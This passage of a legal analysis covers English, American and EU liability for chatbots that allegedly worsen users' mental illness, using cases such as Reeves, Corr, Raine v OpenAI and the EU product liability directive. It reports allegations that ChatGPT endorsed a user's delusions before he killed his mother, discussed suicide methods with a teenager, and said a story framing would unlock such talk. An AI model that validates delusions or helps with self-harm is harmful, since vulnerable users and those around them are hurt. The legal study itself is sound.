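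The user and the developer may both hold copies of the conversations. A living user can usually download them from the account, and UK data protection law entitles the user to a copy of their personal data, but that right ends at death. A bereaved family may have the user's phone and password. Otherwise they may need a court order, which takes longer if the company is abroad. In the United States, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleged in December 2025 that OpenAI was withholding the full record of his conversations with ChatGPT.

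Some of the evidence is available only to the developer. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early whether they can preserve audit logs, metadata and documents about testing. In a chatbot case, they would also want the exact version of the model, the standing instructions in force on each date, any stored notes about the user and the results of automatic safety checks. Without this evidence, an expert cannot properly rerun the conversations.

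A 2025 case shows how much the original chat log matters. Eichenberger and colleagues treated a man who had become psychotic after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He said he had done this after consulting ChatGPT. A blood test proved the poisoning, but the doctors had no access to his conversations. When they asked ChatGPT themselves, its answer mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride. This makes his account plausible, but it doesn't establish what ChatGPT told him, because they asked a different question at a different time.

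Missing records may count against a developer that should have kept them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence benevolently if the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. Mandagere reports that the UKJT would apply this principle to an application developer that ought to have recorded certain inputs but did not. The principle will not help every claimant, because a developer that deleted records under a routine policy has not necessarily done anything wrong. OpenAI, for example, normally deletes a conversation within 30 days after the user does, and privacy law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A developer would be in a much worse position if it deleted records after learning of a likely claim, or if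 its safety staff had reviewed the conversation and kept no note of what they found.

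## When the user's own act completes the harm

The worst harm in these cases often comes from something the user does after the conversations, such as ending their life or attacking someone. The developer will argue that this act, rather than the chatbot, caused the harm. Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain of causation in this way a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act".

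### Acts that break the chain

A free, informed and deliberate act usually breaks the chain of causation, and a very foolish act can also break it. In *McKew v Holland* (1969), a Scottish appeal, a man's leg kept giving way after an accident at work. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail without waiting for help, fell and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that his employer did not have to pay for the second injury.

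The user's own act usually does not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against that act, or if the defendant's wrongdoing had impaired the user's judgment. The rule rests on fairness, so judges look closely at how freely the user acted.

The UKJT's comparison with a knife manufacturer concerns a criminal who misuses an AI system to hurt someone else, not a user who harms themselves. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the developer might still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons quotes the UKJT's view that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be". That reasoning suits misuse by a fraudster better than use by a suicidal teenager, whom the safeguards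 exist to protect.

A user's breach of the terms of service does not automatically break the chain of causation. A company may forbid children to use its chatbot without a parent's consent, but if it knows that many do so anyway, it can foresee the breach. The company has a stronger argument that the chain is broken when an adult works for hours to defeat the safeguards, knowing what they are for.

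### Suicide: *Reeves* and *Corr*

Martin Lynch died by suicide in a London police cell in 1990. The police knew that he was at risk, and a doctor had told them that day to observe him frequently, but officers left open a hatch in the cell door that he used (O'Hanlon, 1999, *Wednesday Law Report*). The doctor had found no sign of mental illness, and the trial judge decided that Mr Lynch's deliberate act was the only cause of his death.

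The House of Lords disagreed in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999). Lord Hoffmann said that the law very rarely requires anyone to protect a person of full understanding from himself. But the police did have that duty, and it would be self-contradictory to hold that they had not caused the death just because Mr Lynch had done exactly what they were supposed to prevent. The judges decided that the police and Mr Lynch had both caused it, and halved the damages of £8,690.

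*Reeves* would help a bereaved family only if the developer had a duty to guard against the user's suicide. The police had locked Mr Lynch up and controlled his surroundings, whereas a developer controls only its side of a conversation. A company that had promised to alert a parent in an emergency would be closer to the police's position.

*Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008) is more useful because it did not depend on custody. Thomas Corr was a maintenance worker at a vehicle factory. In June 1996 a robot arm shot out of a machine and nearly decapitated him, according to Sterling's *Employer liable for worker's suicide*. He was badly injured, became severely depressed and took his own life six years later. The employer accepted responsibility for the accident and the depression, but argued that it should not have to compensate his widow for the income she lost through his death.

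The House of Lords unanimously rejected that argument. Lord Bingham said that the suicide was not a "voluntary, informed decision" by an adult of sound mind, because depression had impaired Mr Corr's capacity to make reasoned judgments about his future. He was not fully responsible, although he was not insane in the criminal-law sense. Because the employer had caused the depression, it could not rely on his decision as a defence.

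The widow also did not have to show that the employer should have foreseen a suicide. According to the legal database i-law, the judges reasoned that depression was a foreseeable result of the accident, and that suicide is not so unusual a consequence of severe depression that the employer could not have foreseen it.

A claim for a suicide therefore requires evidence that a disabling mental illness took away the person's ability to choose. In *Wright v Davidson* (1992), a Canadian case that Lord Bingham discussed, a woman took her own life after a road accident. Her family's claim for the death failed because there was no such evidence.

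For the family of the teenager in the second example, the most important witness may be a psychiatrist who can say that months of conversation caused or worsened a depressive illness. If the psychiatrist can say this, the family can rely on *Corr* directly. Their position is less certain if the teenager was already severely depressed and the chatbot encouraged the suicide without making the depression worse. The family would argue that an act cannot break the chain of causation when the defendant's product urged the person to do it. This is a good argument, particularly when the user is a child, but no English appeal court has considered it in a chatbot case.

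People who survive a suicide attempt can claim for their own injuries under the same principles. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

### The older American rule

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves the defendant of liability. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision developed a mental disorder and took his own life eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway company was not liable for his death. Mrs Corr won her claim in England on similar facts.

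Later courts made exceptions. A jail or psychiatric hospital can be liable because, like the police in *Reeves*, it has custody of the person. Many states also allow a claim if the defendant's negligence made someone so ill that they did not understand what they were doing or could not resist the impulse. This exception is narrower than the rule in *Corr*, since Mr Corr knew what he was doing.

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, which follows a version of this rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant is liable if the injury produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person could still control the act. If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A teenager who discussed a plan over several weeks may not have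 acted on an uncontrollable impulse, so plaintiffs have a reason to allege intentional wrongdoing as well as negligence.

Some states have relaxed the rule further. In *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), a man took his own life after an operation left him in severe pain. The Missouri Supreme Court held that his family did not have to prove he was insane, and that a jury could decide, with expert evidence, whether the surgeon's negligence caused the suicide.

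### Who can claim after a death in England

The Fatal Accidents Act 1976 gives certain relatives a claim if the person who died could have sued for the injury had they lived. They include a spouse or civil partner, a partner who had lived with the person for at least two years, parents, children, and brothers and sisters. The claim has three possible parts:

- Loss of dependency, which is the money or practical help that the relative would have received.
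- Bereavement damages, a fixed sum that the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Only a spouse, civil partner or qualifying live-in partner can receive it or, if the person was under 18 and unmarried, the parents (the mother alone if they were not married to each other).
- Funeral expenses, if the relative paid them.

Loss of dependency is usually the largest part of the damages when a working adult dies. Suppose a father of two with a take-home income of £30,000 a year dies after a chatbot worsened his depression. Courts conventionally assume he would have spent about a quarter of this income on himself, which leaves £22,500 a year for the family. If the judge multiplies this by 14, to convert about 15 years of support into a lump sum paid now, the family receives £315,000.

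A teenager rarely supports anyone, so the parents in the second example would probably receive only the funeral costs and the bereavement sum, which they would share. The estate can claim separately for any injury the teenager suffered before death, but not for what the teenager would have earned afterwards. The whole claim might be worth a few tens of thousands of pounds, which is less than the experts would cost. Scottish law has no fixed bereavement sum. Courts there assess each relative's grief and loss of companionship individually, and often award a parent several times the English figure.

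California juries can also compensate parents for the loss of a child's love and companionship, with no fixed limit in an ordinary case. This is one reason a family with a choice of country would prefer to sue in California.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety. They say he was discussing suicide with it by January and using it for almost four hours a day in his final weeks.

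The parents base much of their case on the chat logs. They say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. They also allege that ChatGPT answered his questions about methods and offered to help him write a farewell note. Adam once wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out.

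In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards before Adam's death by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep the user talking. If they can prove this, a jury may award punitive damages. But the new allegation is still not that OpenAI intended to cause distress, so the case may not fall under the more generous rule in *Tate*, which requires that intent.

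OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, it blames any harm at least partly on Adam's misuse of the product. It points out that its terms forbade anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbade all users to ask about self-harm or get around its protections. The parents say that ChatGPT itself told Adam that it could discuss methods if the request was for a story.

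The company also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot people around him had ignored his requests for help. It says he also reported taking more of a medicine that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. OpenAI argues that the parents quoted his conversations selectively, and has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

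In an English court, the misuse argument would probably be the weakest of these. OpenAI expected distressed teenagers to ask about suicide, since it had trained ChatGPT to respond to such messages. If Adam pretended to be writing a story, that would help OpenAI more, though less if the chatbot had suggested the pretence.

Their son's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious difficulty for the Raines. The man in *Corr* had no history of depression, and nobody disputed that the accident had made him ill. The Raines would need evidence that the chatbot conversations made their son's condition worse or turned his thoughts into a plan.

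OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis resources more than a hundred times could affect causation as well as reasonable care. The company can argue that if a hundred referrals made no difference, a few more would not have saved him. The parents can answer that a careful company would have realised the referrals were not working and done something else, such as ending the conversation. The exchange about leaving something for his family to find would matter a great deal, because it suggests Adam still wanted someone to stop him.

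The case is now one of the coordinated Californian suits, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

### A user who kills while deluded

Suppose the adult in the first example comes to believe that his neighbour is sending the coded signals, and kills the neighbour. He might want to sue the developer for the years he then spends in a secure hospital. English law will almost certainly bar the claim through the illegality defence, under which a court refuses a claim based on the claimant's own serious wrongdoing.

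In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with schizophrenia killed her mother during a psychotic episode. The NHS trust treating her admitted that it had negligently failed to return her to hospital when her condition deteriorated. She pleaded guilty to manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility, and the sentencing judge said that nobody suggested she bore a significant degree of responsibility. The UK Supreme Court still rejected her claim for compensation for her detention, depression and lost inheritance, because a criminal court had held her responsible for the killing and a civil court should not shift that responsibility to the trust.

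That reasoning seemed not to rule out a claim by someone whom a jury had acquitted. Alexander Lewis-Ranwell killed three elderly men in Exeter in 2019, delusionally believing that they were paedophiles. Police had arrested and released him twice in the two days before, although he was plainly very unwell. A jury found him not guilty of murder by reason of insanity, and he sued the private company, NHS trust, council and police force involved. The High Court and a majority of the Court of Appeal allowed his negligence claim to continue.

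The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed those decisions in January 2026. In *Lewis-Ranwell v G4S Health Services* (2026), Lord Hodge and Lord Lloyd-Jones held that a killing without lawful justification is serious enough to trigger the defence even if the killer is not criminally responsible. They regarded the difference between diminished responsibility and insanity as one of degree. They said it would be inconsistent for one court to detain a man to protect the public and another to compensate him for the detention. Lewis-Ranwell also remained liable to his victims' families, because insanity is no defence to a civil claim for battery.

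The strongest opposing argument was that a trial would expose bad care and encourage providers to improve. The judges found this partly persuasive, but thought that inquests and public inquiries were better suited to the task. They also worried about spending public money on such claims. That concern would not apply to a chatbot developer, but this difference is unlikely to change the result, because the court gave the same protection to G4S, a private company.

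The deluded user might keep part of his claim. In *Gray v Thames Trains* (2009), a man developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a rail crash and later killed a pedestrian. The train companies accepted liability for his losses before the killing and disputed only the later losses. The user could similarly claim for the months of illness before the attack. The defence also does not apply to trivial offences, so a man who broke his neighbour's window while deluded would not necessarily lose his claim.

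Suicide is treated differently because it has not been a crime in England since 1961. In *Kirkham v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester* (1989), the Court of Appeal refused to apply the illegality defence against the widow of a severely depressed prisoner who had taken his own life.

### The victim's family

If the user kills someone else, the victim's family does not face the illegality defence, because the victim did nothing wrong. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in California that December, alleging that ChatGPT assured Mr Soelberg that he was not delusional, and endorsed his beliefs that his mother was watching him through a printer and had tried to poison him. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises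 and responds to distress.

Mr Soelberg's own estate has also sued OpenAI. In England, the illegality defence would defeat most of that claim while leaving the mother's untouched.

The mother's estate would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty. Lord Hodge and Lord Lloyd-Jones thought that the families of Mr Lewis-Ranwell's victims would probably have lost on this point if they had sued the same defendants. They cited *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), in which a psychiatric patient had murdered a four-year-old girl. Her mother's claim against the health authority failed, partly because the authority could not have known that this particular child was in danger.

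Mrs Adams's estate would have a better case than those families. If its allegations are true, her son had identified her to the chatbot as his persecutor, and the replies made him more afraid of her. The hospital authority in *Palmer* had only failed to control someone who was already dangerous. The developer's best argument would be that violence was not foreseeable, since most people with delusions never attack anyone. That would be hard to maintain if the user had written about hurting his mother.

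The killing might not break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from careless guards and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because this was just what the guards should have expected. But a developer lacks the control over users that the guards had over the offenders. The family would also want to rely on the reasoning in *Corr* that a person whose judgment is impaired by illness does not choose freely.

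Even a successful English claim for Mrs Adams's death would recover little, because adult children cannot receive bereavement damages and are rarely financially dependent on a parent of 83.

Other suits allege that a chatbot helped plan violence or that its developer ignored a warning. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a claim that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him. In Canada, the family of a girl wounded in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI, which had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police. An English court would be more receptive to a claim that the chatbot helped plan the violence, because a company that supplies a murder plan has contributed to the danger, whereas there is ordinarily no duty to warn the police about a stranger.

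### Sharing the blame

If the user's act does not break the chain of causation, the developer can still ask the court to reduce the damages for contributory negligence, meaning the claimant's own share of the fault. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 allows whatever reduction the judge considers just and equitable. In *Reeves*, the House of Lords held that "fault" includes deliberate acts as well as careless ones, so it could halve the award because of Mr Lynch's suicide. If the claimant has died, the reduction also applies to the relatives' claim.

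The UKJT added a discussion of this defence to its final Statement and sees no reason why the defence should not apply to AI. Its examples include a user who ignores an AI system's warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its example of a driver who follows an AI system's route across soft, tidal sands despite knowing the danger. The driver should not expect to recover the full cost of retrieving the car. The UKJT thinks businesses are more likely than private users to lose damages in this way.

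Unlike the driver in that example, who can see the sand, a man with a delusional disorder cannot properly assess the chatbot's claims, because mistaking them for the truth is part of his illness. Ignoring a message that advises him to see a doctor may be another symptom. The developer would have a better argument about the early weeks, when the man was still well enough to notice that friends, family and perhaps the chatbot were telling him to stop.

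The judges in *Corr* made no reduction in damages, but they disagreed about how far this leniency should go. McLay (2008), in *Corr v IBC*, reproduces a summary of their views by the legal scholar Ken Oliphant. Lord Scott would have taken off 20%. Lord Mance and Lord Neuberger thought a reduction was possible in principle, but that the lower courts had not heard enough argument about it. Only Lord Bingham and Lord Walker would have refused one in any event. A developer could therefore ask for a reduction after a suicide without contradicting *Corr*, particularly if the person's judgment was only mildly impaired.

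The defendant could also cite *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), in which a man with schizophrenia set himself on fire and injured his nephew. The Court of Appeal judged the man by the standard of a reasonable person, without allowing for his illness. But the nephew was an innocent victim who needed compensation. Applying that standard to a claimant whose illness the defendant had caused would be much harsher.

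Courts also compare a child's conduct with that of an ordinary child of the same age. In *Gough v Thorne* (1966), a lorry driver beckoned a 13-year-old girl across a road and a car hit her. The Court of Appeal did not reduce her damages, although an adult might have checked for traffic first. Older children can still bear a substantial share of the responsibility. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car. The trial judge reduced her damages by 90%, but the Scottish appeal court lowered the reduction to 70% and the UK Supreme Court lowered it to 50%.

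A child's lie does not necessarily shift the blame either. In *Yachuk v Oliver Blais* (1949), a nine-year-old boy bought petrol by claiming that his mother's car had run out, then burned himself while playing with the petrol. On appeal from Canada, the Privy Council held the seller fully liable because the boy did not understand the danger. A 16-year-old who tells a chatbot that his questions about suicide are for a story understands much more than that boy did. But if he is also seriously depressed, a court would be reluctant to reduce the damages by much. A parent's failure to supervise him would not count as his fault.

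## Whether a chatbot is a product, and mental illness a form of damage, under UK and EU law

Strict product liability would spare a claimant from proving that the developer was careless, and largely from proving that mental illness was foreseeable. English law already treats mental illness as damage for this purpose. It probably does not treat a chatbot in a web browser as a product, but a new EU directive does.

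### Strict liability under the 1987 Act

Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is strictly liable for the damage the defect causes. The claimant does not have to establish a duty of care, but must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) shows how strict this liability can be. Over a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, some of them before any screening test existed. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infections. A negligence claim over the earliest transfusions would have been very difficult.

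A product means "any goods or electricity", including a component of another product. The producer is normally the manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on the product, or imports it into the UK to sell, is liable in the same way. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify the producer or its own supplier when the injured person asks. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

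Judges decide whether a product is defective by considering how the producer marketed it, what warnings came with it and how people could be expected to use it. Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* explains that judges assess the risk as it stood when the product was supplied, without hindsight. A developer's release of a safer model in 2027 would not by itself prove that its 2025 model was defective.

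The Act covers death, personal injury and more than £275 of damage to private property, but not purely financial loss, so the accountant who spent his savings on patenting an imaginary law of physics could not use the Act to recover his money.

The producer has several defences, and the most important for chatbots is the development risks defence. It applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for a producer to discover the defect. A developer might rely on it against someone who fell ill in early 2023. It would be hard to use after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered users too much. In the blood case, the judge held that a known risk falls outside the defence even if the producer can't tell which products are affected. The blood authority knew that some blood carried the virus, but not which bags were infected. The same reasoning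 would count against a developer who argued that nobody can predict which conversation will go wrong.

Causation is no easier to prove under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 than in negligence. The women who sued over contraceptive pills in *XYZ v Schering* brought their claims under the Act and lost on causation.

### Mental illness as personal injury

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 largely settles whether mental illness counts as damage, because section 45 defines personal injury as including "any other impairment of a person's physical or mental condition". A delusional disorder clearly fits this definition.

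The wording matters because not every liability regime covers mental illness. In *Morris v KLM* (2002), a 16-year-old girl developed clinical depression after another passenger touched her indecently on a flight. She recovered nothing from the airline, because the treaty on air travel covered only "bodily injury" and the House of Lords held that this did not include a purely mental illness.

A judge would probably require a recognised psychiatric illness under the Act, as in negligence. Read literally, "impairment" of a mental condition might cover more. The dependent user could argue that their mental condition is worse than before, even if a psychiatrist would diagnose nothing. But on that reading, someone frightened by a defective kettle could also claim for distress that negligence law does not compensate, and there is little sign that Parliament intended this.

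It is less clear whether the rules on secondary victims apply. The Act makes the producer liable for damage "caused wholly or partly by a defect", with no requirement that the claimant saw an accident. The bereaved parent could argue that the defect caused their depression, which is an impairment of their own mental condition. The developer would answer that Parliament knew the courts restricted such claims, and would have said so if it had meant to abolish those restrictions. After *Paul*, the developer would probably win that argument.

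### Whether software counts as goods

The word "goods" is a much bigger obstacle. The main English authority is *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996). A council used ICL's program to count the people liable for a local tax. The program overstated the number by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low and lost over £1 million. Sir Iain Glidewell, in the Court of Appeal, said that a disk is goods but the program on it is not. If a seller supplies a disk with a faulty program, the disk is defective, just as a car repair manual is defective if its instructions would wreck the engine. In that case, however, an ICL employee had installed the program and taken the disk away, so ICL had supplied no goods. (The council still won, because the contract promised a program that worked.)

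The UKJT reads the 1987 Act similarly. According to SCL, the panel concluded that strict liability typically applies only if the AI is embedded in a tangible product, and Burges Salmon reports that the panel considers a purely software system unlikely to be "goods". Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, on the panel's earlier draft, gives a CD-ROM as an example of a tangible product that would bring AI within the Act. So a developer could face strict liability if it sent customers its model on a disk, but probably not if it offered the same model as a download.

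Later legislation supports the UKJT's view. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate chapters for goods and digital content, which would have been unnecessary if Parliament had thought that all software was goods. The 1987 Act also mentions electricity expressly, and there would have been less need for that if "goods" already included intangible things.

The argument for including software relies mainly on *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates*. A company that had promoted another company's software claimed compensation when the arrangement ended. The rules protected only agents who sell "goods", and the customers had downloaded the software. A High Court judge held in 2016 that it was goods, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018. The UK Supreme Court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which decided in 2021 that supplying a downloaded program for a fee can be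 a sale of goods if the customer receives a permanent licence.

A claimant can add that the 1987 Act implemented a 1985 European directive that covered "all movables", and that the European Commission told the European Parliament in 1988 that this included software. It is also hard to justify making an injured person's rights depend on whether the program came on a disc or as a download, because the danger and the difficulty of finding out what went wrong are the same in both cases.

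These arguments are reasonable for a program that a customer buys and keeps, but much weaker for a chatbot used in a browser. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the user receives no copy of it. The user also gets no permanent licence, and access ends when the subscription does. A judge could therefore accept that downloaded software is goods and still decide that the chatbot's developer is providing a service. *The Software Incubator* also concerned commercial agents rather than injuries, and English judges do not have to follow it in other cases because the ruling came after Brexit took effect.

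The developer could also cite *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a decision of the same court. An Austrian newspaper's health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was separate from the printed paper. A developer would argue that a chatbot's replies are also advice.

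Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports that the Law Commission doubts that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to software, or that the producer of a purely software AI system could be liable under it. Some American judges have let users sue over chatbots as products, but under differently worded state laws.

Someone using a chatbot in a browser in England can probably claim only in contract or negligence. Freshfields quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that otherwise, if nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

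### The same chatbot in a toy and in a browser

Suppose a manufacturer sells a talking bear for £60. The bear sends what a child says to a developer's servers over the home wifi, and reads out the chatbot's reply. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that one such toy, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives.

A ten-year-old might tell a toy bear with a built-in chatbot that people are living in the walls. If the bear agrees, night after night, and the child develops a psychotic illness, the bear is plainly goods, its manufacturer is the producer, and the illness is a personal injury. If the manufacturer is in China, the family can sue the British importer instead. The family would have to prove that the bear was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that it caused the illness, but not that anyone was careless.

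The child's cousin has the same conversations with the same chatbot on the family laptop and also becomes ill. The laptop is goods too, but it is not defective, and the chatbot itself is probably not a product. The cousin therefore has to prove negligence.

The toy manufacturer could rely on *Krone-Verlag* to argue that the bear was sound and only its advice was bad. The comparison is not close, because a newspaper carries an author's words, while the bear generates its own, and the buyer paid for it to do so. A court could also doubt whether a model on a distant server is part of the bear. But it should probably judge the safety of the toy as a whole, including everything it does when a child uses it as intended.

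The model's developer might escape strict liability even in the bear's case. The Act makes the producer of a component liable only if the component is itself a product, and a model that runs on a server probably is not. The toy manufacturer, which may know little about how the model behaves, would be strictly liable to pay the family and would have to rely on its contract with the developer to recover any of the money.

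A phone with a built-in assistant is a harder case. The phone is goods, and its maker advertises the assistant as a feature, so the user has an argument similar to the bear owner's. Someone who installs another company's chatbot app on the phone does not have that argument.

### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cover whether the definition of a product should include software even if the customer receives nothing tangible. It published its *Product liability* consultation paper on 8 October 2026.

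The Law Commission provisionally proposes defining "product" to include AI systems, whether supplied on a physical medium or digitally. A new definition of "supply" would cover downloads and other digital means. Together, these changes should remove the legal difference between a chatbot in a toy bear and one used in a browser, and would probably make the model's developer liable alongside the toy manufacturer.

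The definition would also include the "design components and features of social media and other online platforms". This could help chatbot users, because many of their complaints are about features, such as memory or messages urging them to come back, rather than particular sentences. A developer would find it harder to compare itself to the newspaper in *Krone-Verlag* if the alleged defect were a feature and not a piece of advice.

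The Commission proposes "a new framework for the compensation of psychiatric harm". This goes further than some lawyers had expected. Freshfields had noted that the terms of reference did not mention psychological harm as a separate type of damage, although the EU had made it one. The Commission's list of key proposals covers the framework in a single line, without setting a threshold or specifying who could claim.

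Those two points would decide the claims of the parent and the dependent user. If the framework keeps the requirement of a recognised psychiatric illness, the dependent user gains nothing from it. If it keeps the rules from *Alcock* and *Paul*, the parent still loses, even if the producer admits that its product is defective. The Commission's 1998 proposals would have helped the parent. But if the framework followed them and Parliament left the law of negligence unchanged, the result would be odd, because the parent could recover from a careful developer under the Act but not from a careless doctor in negligence.

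The Commission also proposes a clearer structure for deciding whether a product is defective, because judges and businesses are unsure which considerations determine the safety people are entitled to expect. In cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties", a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. A chatbot claimant would probably ask for this presumption, arguing that nobody outside the company can test the version of the model that was in use two years earlier. A developer that kept the old model and gave the claimant's expert access to it would have a good answer to that argument.

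A presumption of defect does not establish that the defect caused the illness, and causation is the hardest part of most chatbot claims. The proposed "risk-sharing mechanism" might help claimants with causation, depending on its form. For example, courts could award damages in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the illness. In the earlier example of 15 users with a delusional disorder, the chatbot had caused five of the illnesses, but all 15 claims failed. If each user had lost £60,000, proportionate damages would give each of them £20,000, and the developer would pay £300,000, the total harm it caused. But ten users would be compensated for illnesses the chatbot did not cause, and the other five would receive only a third of their losses.

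Producers would keep their existing defences, updated for digital products. The Commission would also change the long-stop, which ends all claims ten years after the producer supplied the product. A substantial modification by the producer would restart the period, and the period would be 25 years for latent harm. Neither change would matter much for chatbots, because the illnesses in the current suits appeared within months.

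The Commission's review will not help anyone soon. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government then has to decide whether to legislate, and it never acted on the Commission's 1998 report on psychiatric illness. It has shown some sign of greater interest this time. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget promised a consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which will build on the Commission's review. Even if the government does legislate, a new Act would probably apply only to products supplied after it came into force.

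### The EU's new directive

The EU has already made most of these changes. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that Directive 2024/2853 extends the definition of a product to software, including updates and AI. According to the directive's introductory text, this includes software that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, so an ordinary chatbot in a browser is a product. The same text treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

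But the same introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product, so a company could argue that its chatbot is a product but its replies are information. The likely answer is that the claim is about a system that tends to endorse delusions, and the replies are evidence of that tendency. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide where to draw the line between the two.

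Personal injury under the directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The introductory text adds that a doctor must have certified the damage, which must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. It also refers to the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). This test is close to the English requirement of a recognised psychiatric illness, so it would cover the adult with delusions but not the dependent user.

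The directive gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage because of a defective product, and sets no special conditions for witnesses or relatives. National courts will have to decide how this applies to a bereaved parent, and their existing rules differ widely. French courts compensate close relatives for grief itself. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a father could claim for his own mental illness, which developed after he learned that a man had sexually abused his young daughter. He had not witnessed the abuse, and an English court would have rejected his claim.

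#### Disclosure and presumptions

The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Someone who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents. In a chatbot case, these could include test results and the chatbot's standing instructions at the time. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This is a larger change in countries such as Germany, where parties traditionally have few rights to see each other's documents, than it would be in England, where disclosure is routine.

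The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. A burn meets this test for an overheating battery, but whether a psychotic illness meets it for a sycophantic chatbot is much less certain, because the evidence consists mostly of individual cases.

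A claimant who cannot use those presumptions may rely on another. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. One example in the introductory text is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Another is the link between a medicine and the start of a health condition, which is closer to the link between a chatbot and a psychosis. A claimant could cite this second example if the developer objects that the difficulty concerns the workings of the user's mind.

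This presumption would make less difference in England than in some EU countries. An English claimant already has to show only that causation is more likely than not, whereas a German judge must normally be convinced of it. The company can rebut any of the presumptions, for example with medical records showing that the delusion began before the user opened an account.

#### When and where it applies

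The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so the directive will not help people whom GPT-4o harmed in 2025. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, and replacing a chatbot's underlying model would probably be a substantial modification. Smaller updates may not be, but a developer that still controls its software remains responsible for defects its updates introduce.

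Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, its residents cannot rely directly on the directive in a claim against a developer, because a directive does not by itself create obligations for private companies. National judges have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who suffers a loss because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state.

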